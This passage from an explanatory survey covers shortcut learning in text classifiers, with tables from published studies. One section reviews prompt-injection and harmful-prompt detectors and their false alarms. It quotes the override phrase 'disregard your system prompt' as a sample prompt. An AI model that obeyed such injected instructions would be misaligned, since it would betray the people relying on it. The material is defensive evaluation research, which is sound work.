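Chew and colleagues conclude that misleading words gain too much weight because their vectors move towards those of relevant words. But the vectors could also move because the classifier relies on the misleading words. The classifier calculates its output from the last layer, so any word it treats as a sign of complaint will tend to end up near "disappointing" there.

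The score can also help to find suspect words. Chew and colleagues had no unfiltered data for a reference classifier, so they used the fine-tuned model itself. Three people judged the 50 highest-scoring words in each dataset. The majority called 53% spurious for the film reviews in SST-2, 43% for CivilComments and 40% for Amazon. The method that compares attention scores across datasets had reached 32% on SST-2. These percentages may be too high, because the words judged spurious include "not" for film reviews and "average" and "flashy" for Amazon, which can all change the opinion a review expresses.

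If fine-tuning makes words lose their ordinary meaning, limiting how much it can change the model should help. Chew and colleagues call this approach NFL, for "doN't Forget your Language", and tried four versions. The first freezes the language model and trains only the final classification layer. The second adds a penalty when a token's output vector turns away from its original direction. The third penalises changes in the model's parameters:

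penalty = λ × Σ (θ(i) − θ₀(i))²

where θ₀(i) is a parameter's value before fine-tuning, θ(i) is its current value and λ sets the strength. The last version, prompt tuning, freezes the model and trains a few extra vectors that it reads along with the text.

The table gives accuracy on new texts with the same skew as the training data and on unfiltered texts that contain at least one of the misleading words.

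| Training | Amazon, skewed | Amazon, unfiltered | CivilComments, skewed | CivilComments, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Frozen model | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on output vectors | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Penalty on parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
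| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did little better than guessing once the skew was gone. The penalty on parameters recovered most of the loss and lowered the score on skewed data by less than two points. The frozen model, which is the closest of these to a simple classifier on ready-made embeddings, still lost 12 points on Amazon, so freezing the embeddings reduced the reliance but did not end it.

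A developer who has only skewed data would find it hard to choose λ, because the benefit appears only on unfiltered texts. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that NFL also can't undo associations from pretraining. For example, "ticket" might already be close to "fare" and "price" in the original model, which would tie it to billing before fine-tuning began.

### Shortcuts in synonyms, styles and subjects

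A language model can also learn shortcuts that don't depend on any particular word. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of such shortcuts from Yelp reviews, beer reviews, and short texts labelled with one of four emotions (GoEmotions).

The simplest version added "honestly" to every five-star Yelp review, 75% of four-star reviews, 50% of three-star reviews, 25% of two-star reviews and none of the one-star reviews. A second version used 15 phrases with a similar meaning, such as "frankly speaking". A third began each review with a statement that it was written in a certain country or city, and named a country rather than a city more often in reviews with higher ratings. None of the countries and cities in the test reviews appeared in the training reviews.

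For style, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the texts in formal or casual English, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway. For concepts, the task was to predict a beer's rating for palate, or how it feels in the mouth. They attached a passage about the beer's aroma or appearance to each palate review. In one version, aroma passages were more common at higher palate ratings. In the other, the aroma passage had the same rating as the palate review.

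They fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models on these texts and tested each model twice, first with the training correlation intact and then with it reversed or otherwise broken. The table shows how many points of macro F1 (the average F1 over the categories) each model lost on the second test.

| Shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions: "honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
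| Emotions: 15 similar phrases | 33.7 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 19.1 |
| Emotions: country or city | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Emotions: formal or casual | 49.1 | 35.9 | 36.7 | 31.5 |
| Emotions: Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Beer: aroma or appearance | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Beer: opinion of the aroma | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

BERT's loss on countries and cities shows most clearly what embeddings add to the problem. A count-based classifier would have had no weights for new place names, so it could hardly have used this shortcut on the test texts. BERT could use it because the new countries had embeddings similar to those of the old ones.

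The Llama models made little use of the place names but relied heavily on style. Larger models were not always more robust. On Yelp, the word "honestly" lowered the score of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 56.2 points and that of the 7-billion version by only 4.2, though the larger drop was not statistically significant and may reflect very uneven training runs. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact drops are a poor guide to how current models behave.

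Zhou and colleagues also tested three methods designed to resist shortcuts, and none worked in every case. One of them, A2R, selects whole sentences and bases its decision on those. On Yelp, its score fell only 0.4 points when the shortcut was the place names, which sit in a sentence of their own. It fell 32.0 points when the shortcut was formal or casual style, compared with 21.5 for BERT. Some rewritten texts may also have changed category, since a lukewarm review can easily become more positive or negative in another style.

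### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Naive Bayes is a generative classifier because it uses P(text | category), the probability of the text given each category. Logistic regression and an ordinary fine-tuned BERT are discriminative because they estimate P(category | text) directly. Some researchers, mostly working with images, have found that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) tested this on text in *Generative vs Discriminative?* and found the opposite.

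In the help desk example, naive Bayes adds 0.69 to the score for billing over outage each time "ticket" appears, regardless of how well other words identify the category. A discriminative classifier can give the word less weight, but it may not.

Kasa and colleagues first used artificial data containing a relevant number, a misleading number that matched the category 90% of the time, and some noise. They trained a discriminative network with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440, using the same data and optimiser. The discriminative network drew an almost straight boundary based mainly on the relevant number. The generative network's boundary bent towards the majority of examples, and its accuracy fell to nearly chance as they added noise. More data did not fully solve this. Two small transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2, differed in the same way.

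The comparison may disadvantage the generative approach more than it appears to. Within each category, the misleading number follows a mixture of two bell curves, one for the 90% and one for the 10%. The generative network could describe it only with a single bell curve, so it couldn't represent the minority well. With unlimited data and a correct description of each category, both approaches would arrive at the same probabilities. Naive Bayes also describes the categories incorrectly, because it treats words as independent, so the warning still applies to it.

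To run a test on real language, Kasa and colleagues used a language model to rewrite SST-2 film reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the strongest version, 90% of the positive training reviews were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were in Shakespearean English, while the test reviews had random styles. The generative classifier was GPT-2 with the label placed before the text, so it could calculate the text's probability under each label. Its worst-group accuracy was close to zero, compared with about 27% for BERT.

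Kasa and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models, presumably measured on reviews that kept the training correlation. The figure can't come from the test with random styles, because the four groups there are about equally large, and a classifier that gets one group entirely wrong can't score much above 75%.

They also trained GPT-2 with the label after the text, so it predicts the category in one step, much as a discriminative model does. The table shows worst-group accuracy on CivilComments.

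| Model size | BERT | GPT-2, label first | GPT-2, label last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million parameters | 38.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| 30 million | 43.3% | 27.1% | 52.9% |
| 120 million | 42.2% | 36.7% | 54.0% |
| Standard pretrained version | 44.8% | 32.8% | 40.6% |

Kasa and colleagues treat the zero as a complete failure on the hardest demographic group, but the model probably learned nothing useful, about identity terms or anything else. Its overall accuracy (88.6%) and weighted F1 (0.833) are exactly what a program would get by calling every comment harmless. The larger models are better evidence. Among them, GPT-2 did worse than BERT in all three versions when the label came first, but only in the standard pretrained version when the label came last. BERT and GPT-2 also differ in design and pretraining, so it is fairer to compare GPT-2 with the label first to GPT-2 with the label last.

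### Which of two features wins

In 2026, a researcher tested which feature Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, uses when two features fit the training labels equally well. In one experiment, the model learned to separate Spanish texts containing computer code from English prose. Given Spanish prose and English texts containing code, it then sorted them by language.

The experiment covered 37 features, from capital letters and formal style to lying. They formed 663 usable pairs, and each pair competed twice, with the features matched up in both possible ways, for a total of 1,326 contests. The researcher gave each feature a strength, much like a chess rating, so that

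average log-odds in favour of A on conflicting texts ≈ strength(A) − strength(B)

The researcher left out each pair in turn and used strengths estimated from the other pairs to predict its winner. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs after fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. A probe is a linear classifier trained on a language model's internal activations while the model stays unchanged. These probes used the activations averaged over all the words of a passage.

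A short calculation explains why probes are so predictable. Suppose that switching feature A on moves the average activation by a vector a, and feature B moves it by b. A probe trained on texts where the two always agree will point roughly along a + b. On a text that has A but not B, its score relative to the midpoint between the categories is

(a − b) · (a + b) / 2 = (|a|² − |b|²) / 2

so the feature that moves the activations further wins.

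The same calculation applies to a classifier that chooses the category with the closest average word counts. At the help desk, changing an outage footer to a billing footer changes the count of "ticket" by 2, while changing the subject from outage to billing changes the average counts of "invoice" and "down" by 0.95 each. Repetition gives the footer more weight because the classifier squares these differences. The footer contributes 4 and the two relevant words together contribute about 1.8, so an outage report with a billing footer would go to the billing team.

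Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features for Qwen3-1.7B. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (flattering agreement with a user's mistake) and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. A developer who trains a classifier to catch lies could therefore get one that instead detects an incidental difference in style between the true and false examples. In a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, all of these features were stronger after fine-tuning, especially harmful advice.

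Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned model rely on it more, even when the model had been relying mainly on another feature. The instruction barely affected the probe, because it changed the model's answer much more than its representation of the passage. Making the less-used feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, also shifted fine-tuned models far more than probes.

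AI agents did most of the programming, and the researcher did not review the code in detail. The researcher thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but that the overall story has about an 80% chance of being right. The largest worry is the passages, which a language model wrote and the researcher only spot-checked.

### False alarms in prompt screening

Probes are useful in practice because they can screen prompts for harmful requests with little compute. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared them with a multinomial naive Bayes classifier that used only single words and short word sequences. On prompts from the same collections as the training data, the probes were at least 98% accurate, and naive Bayes was between 84% and 100% accurate, usually above 95%. Similar accuracy alone doesn't show that the two methods relied on the same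 evidence.

The stronger evidence comes from prompts in which GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of a request with something innocent but kept the sentence structure. For instance, it turned a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless, but 83% to 100% after GPT-4o paraphrased them to change their structure. The probes had evidently learned how people phrase harmful requests. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

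A related kind of screening detects prompt injection, which is text meant to make a language model ignore its instructions. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) directly compared word counts with language models by training three detectors on the same data: logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, and fine-tuned versions of the language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They tested for false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts and on harmless prompts about subjects such as security or system instructions. Some of the prompts about these subjects came from public collections, and others were written for the test.

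| Measure | TF-IDF | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on ordinary test prompts | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| False alarms, ordinary harmless prompts | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| False alarms, security-related, public collections | 46.2% | 46.1% | 31.4% |
| False alarms, security-related, written for the test | 33.2% | 48.4% | 48.1% |

DeBERTa cut ordinary false alarms by about three quarters. But it did little better than TF-IDF across all the security-related prompts, with a false alarm rate of 38.3% compared with 40.9%.

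The TF-IDF detector's largest weights in favour of an attack were on common words, including "and", "the" and "you". The words "disregard", "hidden" and "instructions" ranked below them. These three words are relevant, since many attacks tell a model to disregard its instructions, but their meaning depends on context. The detector gave a 71.7% probability of attack to a prompt asking why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. A language model can in principle tell a quoted order from a real one, but the fine-tuned models often failed on such prompts.

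Prompt structure was a cause as well as vocabulary. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public prompts with a structure such as "act as a…" and 24.7% of the others. Raising the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because DeBERTa gave about a third of all the harmless security-related prompts an attack probability of at least 90%.

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) looked for single words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts. They removed unsuitable words with the help of GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words, to form a test set called NotInject.

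| Detector | Harmless prompts with trigger words passed | Ordinary harmless prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |

PromptGuard flagged nearly three quarters of ordinary harmless prompts, so its result isn't clear evidence of extreme sensitivity to trigger words. ProtectAI v2 gives clearer evidence, since its false-alarm rate rose from 13.8% to 43.4% when the prompts contained trigger words. Llama Guard 3 raised almost no false alarms but missed most attacks, so a low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that a classifier works well.

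In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that inserting a word common in attacks, such as "override", into a harmless prompt raised refusals by up to 50%, while inserting another technical term of similar length into the same prompt did not. They also found a shortcut based on position, which a bag-of-words classifier could not learn because it ignores word order. Given pairs of harmless exam questions, a Llama 3 model that had gone through a common form of training against prompt injection refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, probably because attacks in the training data tend to come late in a prompt.

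Newer screening models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 2.7% of those with three. Qwen3Guard went from none to 3.5%, and Granite from 1.8% to 10.6%. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, flagged no prompts. Each set has only 113 prompts, so 3.5% is four false alarms, but the first three models flagged more prompts when there were more trigger words, as one would expect if they add up suspicious words.

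Training on harmless examples with trigger words also lowers the false-alarm rate, though perhaps only for similar examples. Li and Liu ran their detector on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged as attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens and retrained the detector with them. The share of NotInject prompts that it correctly labelled harmless rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and it caught slightly more attacks. However, the same language model wrote both the new training texts and the NotInject prompts, following much the same instructions.

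Shire and Kim added 419 harmless security-related prompts to DeBERTa's training data. False alarms fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the test, which resembled the new examples, but stayed at 31% on prompts from public collections.

Even the low false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts can be too high when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculate that if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, only 7% of DeBERTa's alarms would be real. However, some apparent false alarms may be labeling mistakes. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces another screening model, describes harmless prompts that the model flagged because they opened with a phrase typical of attacks. It also describes many flagged prompts that were arguably mislabeled as safe in the benchmark.

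## Reducing reliance by changing the words or the data

A developer who finds that a classifier relies on misleading words can delete those words, or change the training data until they no longer predict a category. Deletion takes less work, and in a word-count classifier it is certain to stop the words from directly affecting any score, because the classifier ignores words outside its vocabulary.

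### Boilerplate, stop words and cut-offs

The simplest remedy for the help desk is to strip the footers before counting words. "Ticket" appears nowhere else, so it drops out of the vocabulary. The reply that quoted five old footers then goes to the outage team because it contains "down". Mail programs often indent or break the lines they quote, so the stripping rule will probably miss some footers. These do little harm after retraining because the classifier has no weight for "ticket", though it may have weights for footer words that customers also use.

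Stripping can also remove useful evidence. A reply may say only "still not working, see below", and if the software deletes all quoted text, it also deletes the description of the fault.

A standard stop-word list would make the help desk's classifier worse. Such lists don't include "ticket", so the classifier would still rely on it. The English lists in NLTK and scikit-learn would both remove "down", the best sign of an outage, and scikit-learn's would also remove "bill". The company could add "ticket" to the list by hand, but the same fix wouldn't work at a theatre, where the word helps show what a message is about.

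Renaming the word does not have the same effect as deleting it. If the company changed "ticket" to "case" in all its old footers, "case" would have the same counts and get the same weight. To avoid this in their own edits, Ravuru and Srivastava tell GPT-4o in the prompt that swapping in a near-synonym does not count as removing a pattern.

Stop lists also miss many misleading words. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) lists seemingly irrelevant words that linear classifiers used to judge film reviews. A stop list would remove some of these words, such as "my", "has" and "its", but not others, such as "romantic", "horror" and "script".

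A document-frequency cut-off deletes every word found in more than a set share of the documents. "Ticket" is in all 3,000 messages, while "invoice" and "down" are each in at most 1,100, or 37%, so any cut-off between 37% and 100% removes "ticket" and keeps the two relevant words. But a word printed only by the billing form would be in 33% of the messages, and a cut-off of 35% could delete "invoice" and "down" while keeping that boilerplate word. Cut-offs also delete words that are in every document but matter because of how often they occur in each one, such as the numbers in the Reuters earnings stories.

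### Finding spurious words by matching sentences

To decide which words to delete, Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, train a second classifier that sorts words instead of texts. They start with a logistic regression on word counts and take the words with the largest weights. For film reviews, these include "Spielberg" on the positive side and "Seagal", the action star, on the negative side. "Seagal" has a larger weight than "failure".

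For each sentence containing such a word, they look for a sentence without it where the surrounding words are as similar as possible. They measure similarity with BERT embeddings of up to five words on either side. They then estimate the word's treatment effect, meaning how much the label changes when another word takes its place:

τ(w) = (1 / N) × Σ (y(s) − y(s*))

Here s runs over the N sentences that contain the word w, s* is the best match for s, and y is 1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive review, and its match, with "rare" in place of "refreshing", comes from a negative one, so this pair contributes 2. "Smoothly under the direction of Spielberg" and its match, which has "Kevin" in place of "Spielberg", are both positive, so that pair contributes 0.

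Good matches are often hard to find, and a poor match provides little evidence about the word. Wang and Culotta therefore give the second classifier several measures of match quality, along with the treatment effect and the word's original weight. They train it on words that people have labelled spurious or genuine. The table shows its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random spurious word as more suspect than a random genuine one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

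| Dataset | Texts | Words labelled spurious | Words labelled genuine | AUC, same dataset | AUC, trained on the related dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10,662 | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 20,232 | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 15,216 | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 6,774 | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

They then deleted words from the original classifier, starting with the most suspect, and tested it on texts where a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, such as complaints about a Spielberg film. On these texts, AUC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. Accuracy rose by up to 20 points for toxic comments and 30 for toxic tweets. The toxicity gains are less impressive than they look, because that test group contains only harmless texts, so deleting almost any word that counts towards toxicity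 would raise accuracy.

AUC for both kinds of review fell by about 20 points on texts where the spurious word pointed to the right label. These texts outnumbered the misleading ones, so the overall score fell too. Deleting the words makes sense if the company expects its data to change, or if errors on the misleading texts are especially harmful.

Keeping only words from a fixed sentiment dictionary of about 7,800 entries gave scores 0.05 to 0.2 lower. The dictionary lacked "typo", which is a complaint in a Kindle review, and "joke" can be praise or an insult.

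Matching would not help with "ticket" because every footer contains the word, so there is no similar footer without it for comparison. The treatment effect also depends only on whether a word is present, but the footers differ in how often they repeat it.

### Rewritten copies with the opposite label

Counterfactual augmentation keeps the vocabulary and adds training texts. Someone rewrites a text just enough to change its correct category, then adds the rewritten copy to the training data with its new label.

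Kaushik and colleagues paid online workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive, changing no more than necessary. "Romantic" usually stays in both versions, so it occurs about equally often with each label and stops being evidence for either. Each review took about five minutes to revise, and the whole study, which also covered natural language inference, cost $10,778.

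They trained a support vector machine and naive Bayes on TF-IDF scores and tested both on original and revised reviews.

| Training reviews | Support vector machine, original | Support vector machine, revised | Naive Bayes, original | Naive Bayes, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 82.4% | 48.2% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 91.2% |
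| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 84.3% | 42.8% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 85.2% | 48.4% |

The equal mix raised accuracy on revised reviews by more than 30 points. Some of this gain may come from learning how the workers write, since even naive Bayes could tell revised reviews from original ones 69.2% of the time. Texts from other sources are a fairer test. Training naive Bayes on the equal mix instead of 3,400 original reviews raised its accuracy from 66.9% to 82.6% on Amazon reviews, from 64.6% to 73.9% on Twitter and from 77.5% to 89.6% on Yelp. The support vector machine gained only 2 to 6 points.

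For naive Bayes, the proportion of revised reviews matters more than the total amount of data. The classifier did better when trained on 3,400 paired reviews than on all 20,700, even when tested on original reviews. Its weights come directly from word counts, and 1,700 revised reviews hardly change the counts from 19,000 others.

The help desk would have the same problem. If the company rewrote 100 messages from each category into each of the other two without changing the footers, billing and outage would have 1,200 messages each. "Ticket" would appear 4,400 times in billing and 2,600 times in outage, so each occurrence would add ln(4,400 / 2,600) = 0.53 for billing over outage, down from 0.69. Ten occurrences would still outweigh one "down". If the company rewrote every message into both other categories, "ticket" would appear equally often in all three and its weight would be zero.

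### Replacing words with their antonyms

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, automate the rewriting. They look for pairs of nearly identical contexts with opposite labels, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book", and treat the words that differ as genuine signs of the label. On film reviews, this picked out 32 words, 27 of them correctly. The software then replaces every such word in a training text with an antonym from an online dictionary and reverses the label.

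The classifier was a logistic regression on a bag of words. The table gives its accuracy on original test texts and on versions that people had edited to reverse the opinion.

| Training data | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, edited | Film sentences, original | Film sentences, edited | Kindle sentences, original | Kindle sentences, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 81.6% | 61.5% | 71.1% | 60.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
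| With automatic copies | 74.2% | 74.4% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| With copies based on a human word list | 77.3% | 85.7% | 68.5% | 72.6% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| With copies written by people | 81.8% | 86.9% | 70.5% | 76.2% | not tested | not tested |

Without any copies, accuracy was 20.1, 10.6 and 37.4 points lower on the edited texts than on the originals. The fully automatic method recovered 12.9, 5.5 and 11.0 points. The gains of 12% to 25% reported in the abstract required people to go through the whole vocabulary and list up to 285 genuine words. Accuracy on the original texts fell by 7.4 points for film reviews with automatic copies and by 13.6 for Kindle reviews with the human list, though Wang and Culotta call this loss slight.

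The weights improved but were not fully corrected. The weight of "free", which often appears in complaints about free Kindle books, rose from −1.41 to −0.92, and the weight of "awesome" rose from 0.58 to 1.84. Changing the penalty on large weights was no substitute for the copies, since it improved accuracy on edited texts by at most two points over the default.

Replacing words with their antonyms suits sentiment classification, but a topic word like "invoice" has no antonym. For topic classification, Wang and Culotta suggest that the software could swap in words from another subject, such as by changing "watch the game" to "watch the debate".

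### Genuine words that nobody edits

If an editor replaces "invoice" with "down" in a billing message but overlooks "refund", then "refund" appears in both categories and loses weight, as "ticket" does. This is the main objection Joshi and He (2021) raise in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In their example, changing "eating" to "drinking" turns an entailment into a contradiction. A naive Bayes classifier trained on only those two versions gives every other word a weight of zero, including "two" in "two children", although changing "two" to "three" would also have changed the answer.

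They prove a version of this for a linear model in which some features are genuine and others spurious. If the edits change all the genuine features, the model learns to ignore the spurious ones. But the model can't distinguish a genuine feature that the edits leave unchanged from a spurious one, so it can do worse than a model trained without edits unless the edits cover most of the genuine evidence.

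Joshi and He also fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 SNLI sentence pairs and 700 versions edited only by inserting words. The model scored 79.3% on new edits of this kind but 55.0% on edits involving negation. When trained on 1,400 unedited pairs instead, it scored 74.9% on the insertions and 69.3% on the negation edits. Augmentation worked better on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, where training on edits that replaced single words raised accuracy on every other kind of edit they tested.

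Editors also have habits, which can strengthen an existing shortcut. Among SNLI hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't", the share labeled contradiction was even larger in the edited data than in the original data. On MultiNLI examples that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) likewise found that adding edited pairs helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. They see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data if writing a new example takes about as long. But their result concerns natural language inference, and it isn't a reason to avoid trying edits with naive Bayes on reviews, where they helped much more than the same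 amount of ordinary data.

### Edits written by a language model

Language models make edits much cheaper. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, ranked word pairs in SNLI by a variant of local mutual information (LMI) that uses the logarithm of the count. Ordinary LMI ranked "in the" first for contradiction, while the variant ranked "nobody is" first. GPT-5 mini then rewrote the captions of examples containing the top pairs so that the answer changed, and left the hypotheses unchanged. Two language models had to approve each edit. "Nobody is" had appeared only in contradictions, but among the test examples and their edits, half of its uses were contradictions.

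Román Jaimes measured the consistency of ELECTRA-Small, a small neural classifier, as the share of cases where it labelled both the original and the edited version correctly. Fine-tuning on about 29,000 originals and edits raised consistency from 63.5% to 81.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, freshly sampled for each pass through the data, gave the same consistency and kept accuracy on ordinary examples at 88.4%.

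The same procedure produced the training edits and the test edits, so the 81.0% may partly reflect familiarity with GPT-5 mini's way of editing. The instructions could also create a new shortcut. For entailments, they required GPT-5 mini to confirm the details of the hypothesis explicitly, which probably increases the number of words the two sentences share. Joshi and He had found that human edits strengthened the link between shared words and entailment.

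### Reweighting the examples

A developer can also balance the data without writing anything, by making some examples count for more in training. Serrano and colleagues did this for thousands of words at once. They gave each training example i a weight q(i) and calculated each word's weighted share in each category:

q(y | w) = (total weight of examples with word w and label y) / (total weight of examples with word w)

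They then chose the weights that minimised

Σ (q(y | w) − 1 / K)²

where the sum runs over all words and labels, and K is the number of categories. The example weights had to be positive and add up to 1. Only words in at least 100 examples counted, which left between 3,770 and 6,854 words per dataset.

The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the actual shares and balanced ones. The figures for word pairs come from 200 random pairs in each dataset.

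| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| QQP | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| MultiNLI | 2.2 | 8.4 | not tested | not tested |

Reweighting made MultiNLI worse. Serrano and colleagues point out that the dataset had little imbalance to begin with. But the optimisation could have kept the weights equal, so it probably went wrong.

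On the other three datasets, they trained new models with the weights and repeated their permutation test, which compares accuracy where a word has its usual label with accuracy where it doesn't. RoBERTa's p-values rose but stayed tiny on SNLI (at most 3.2 × 10^-14) and QQP (at most 1.2 × 10^-5). On QNLI, where the evidence had been mixed, they rose to between 0.26 and 0.76, so the test no longer detected reliance. The LSTMs still relied on the words on all three datasets, which pretraining can't explain because they had none. On QQP, their p-value even fell, from about 10^-638 to 10^-762. These p-values show that reliance on the words persisted, but they don't measure how much of it reweighting removed.

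Balancing the data may leave a neural model treating single words much as before, because the model can learn from word pairs instead. Balancing "nobody" means giving a lot of weight to the 13 SNLI examples that contain the word but aren't labeled as contradictions, and any pair of words in those examples gains weight too. Thirteen examples also cover little of how people use "nobody", however heavily they are weighted.

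### How much balance is desirable

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing single words across labels leaves pairs of words unbalanced, and that balancing every combination leaves a model nothing to learn. They describe an arms race between datasets and models. Researchers built SWAG, a test of common sense, by filtering out examples that a model solved easily, and the first models tested on it scored 59%. BERT soon reached 86%, and researchers responded with new datasets and more aggressive filtering.

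They also think full balance is undesirable. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. A dataset with as many unhappy recipients as happy ones would keep a model from learning this assumption. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think a model should not rely on. They also accept that partial balancing can improve performance on new data.

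One alternative they propose is to let a classifier abstain when it is unsure. They gave RoBERTa a sentence saying that, to the writer's "great surprise", a film had turned out different than expected. The sentence could be praise or a complaint, but the model was 99.99% confident that it was positive. A classifier that relies on the footer would be just as confident, so abstaining works only if training also teaches the classifier when to be unsure.

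For topics, full balance has the same drawback as the competency rule. At the help desk, the objective of Serrano and colleagues would not affect "ticket", because the word appears in every message and is therefore already balanced. But it would favor balancing "invoice", for example by giving each outage message that contains the word 20 times the weight of a billing message that does.

### When changing the data is enough

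A naive Bayes classifier that counts only single words can't use word pairs instead. Balancing the misleading words and leaving the relevant ones unchanged can therefore solve the problem completely, even where a large neural model would find the same signal in phrasing or style.

Reweighting works for the combined collection of emails and web messages, which has 800 outage emails, 200 billing emails, 200 outage web messages and 800 billing web messages. If each billing email and each outage web message counts four times, "regards" is equally common in both categories and its naive Bayes weight is zero. "Invoice" stays informative because how much a message counts depends only on its source and category. However, 400 messages now make up half of the total count, so a few unusual ones can distort the naive Bayes weights of other words.

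Logistic regression fits all its weights together, so equal totals aren't always enough. The misleading word must also be balanced among messages that are otherwise alike. Reweighting by source does this for "regards" if emails about outages describe them in the same words as web messages do.

Reweighting can't break the link between "ticket" and billing in the messages with the original footers, because every billing message has the word four times and no other message does. The company has to strip the footers, drop the word, or write billing messages without the four repetitions and other messages with them. Dropping a word is enough only if no other word carries the same information, and in the fake-news collection that Verma audited, many other words did.

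## Reducing reliance by changing the training

A developer can also change the training objective instead of the texts. NFL regularisation did this by limiting how much fine-tuning could change a language model, whereas attention heads are switched off after training. The methods below differ mainly in what someone has to know about the shortcut beforehand.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

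Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group of texts on which a shortcut fails has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of L(g, θ)

Here θ are the classifier's parameters, and L(g, θ) is its average loss on the training texts in group g. The groups are the same ones used to compute worst-group accuracy, and every training text needs a group label.

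In the help desk's combined collection, 80% of emails are about outages and every email contains "regards". Suppose a classifier uses only that word. Ordinary training makes it give every email an 80% probability of being about an outage, so its loss is 0.22 on outage emails and 1.61 on billing emails. Group DRO lowers the larger loss until both are 0.69, which happens when the probability is 50% and "regards" has no weight. The classifier's accuracy drops from 80% to 50%, and it can improve only by using other words.

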